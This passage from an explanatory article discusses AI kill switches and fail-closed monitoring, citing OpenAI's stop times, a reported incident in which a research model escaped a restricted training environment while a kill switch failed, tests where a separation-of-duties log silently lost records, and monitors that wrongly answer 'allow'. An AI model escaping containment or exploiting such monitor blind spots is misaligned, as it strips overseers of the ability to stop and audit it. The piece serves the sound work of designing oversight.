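Those 35 seconds begin only after a person or program decides to stop the job. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after a concern surfaces, and that staff then have to pause the affected work. Training jobs stop automatically, without waiting for a person, if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. Stopping a model does not reverse what it has already done, and a program it started earlier may keep running.

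### What happens when the monitor breaks?

A kill switch can fail when someone needs it. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that one failed during a September 2026 incident in which a research model got out of a restricted training environment. OpenAI announced Control Room less than two months later.

Control Room fails closed. If it breaks, or if someone turns it off or tampers with it, the software that runs the models refuses every request until the system recovers. OpenSSH made a similar choice in 2026 when it stopped accepting connections without a working sandbox. OpenAI's system already covers all of the company's research on frontier models, so a single fault could interrupt all of that work. That risk is reasonable for research jobs, which can usually wait, but it would be harder to accept for an agent halfway through repairing a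 hospital's database.

A system designed to fail closed may not always do so. Jing deliberately broke parts of the separation-of-duties system, for example by removing its policy file or making its log unwritable, and it failed closed in 87.5% of those tests. The log also lost records, with no visible failure, when several programs wrote to it at the same time. It lost 9.7% with two programs and 31.3% with eight. Before Jing fixed this by making the programs take turns, an auditor would have been reviewing an incomplete history without knowing it.

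Failing closed also works only when software can detect the failure. Software can tell when a monitor has stopped responding, but it can't tell a monitor that wrongly answers "allow" from one that is working properly. Fixed refusals, such as Claude Code's rules that run before the classifier, still apply when the monitor is wrong because they don't depend on its answer.
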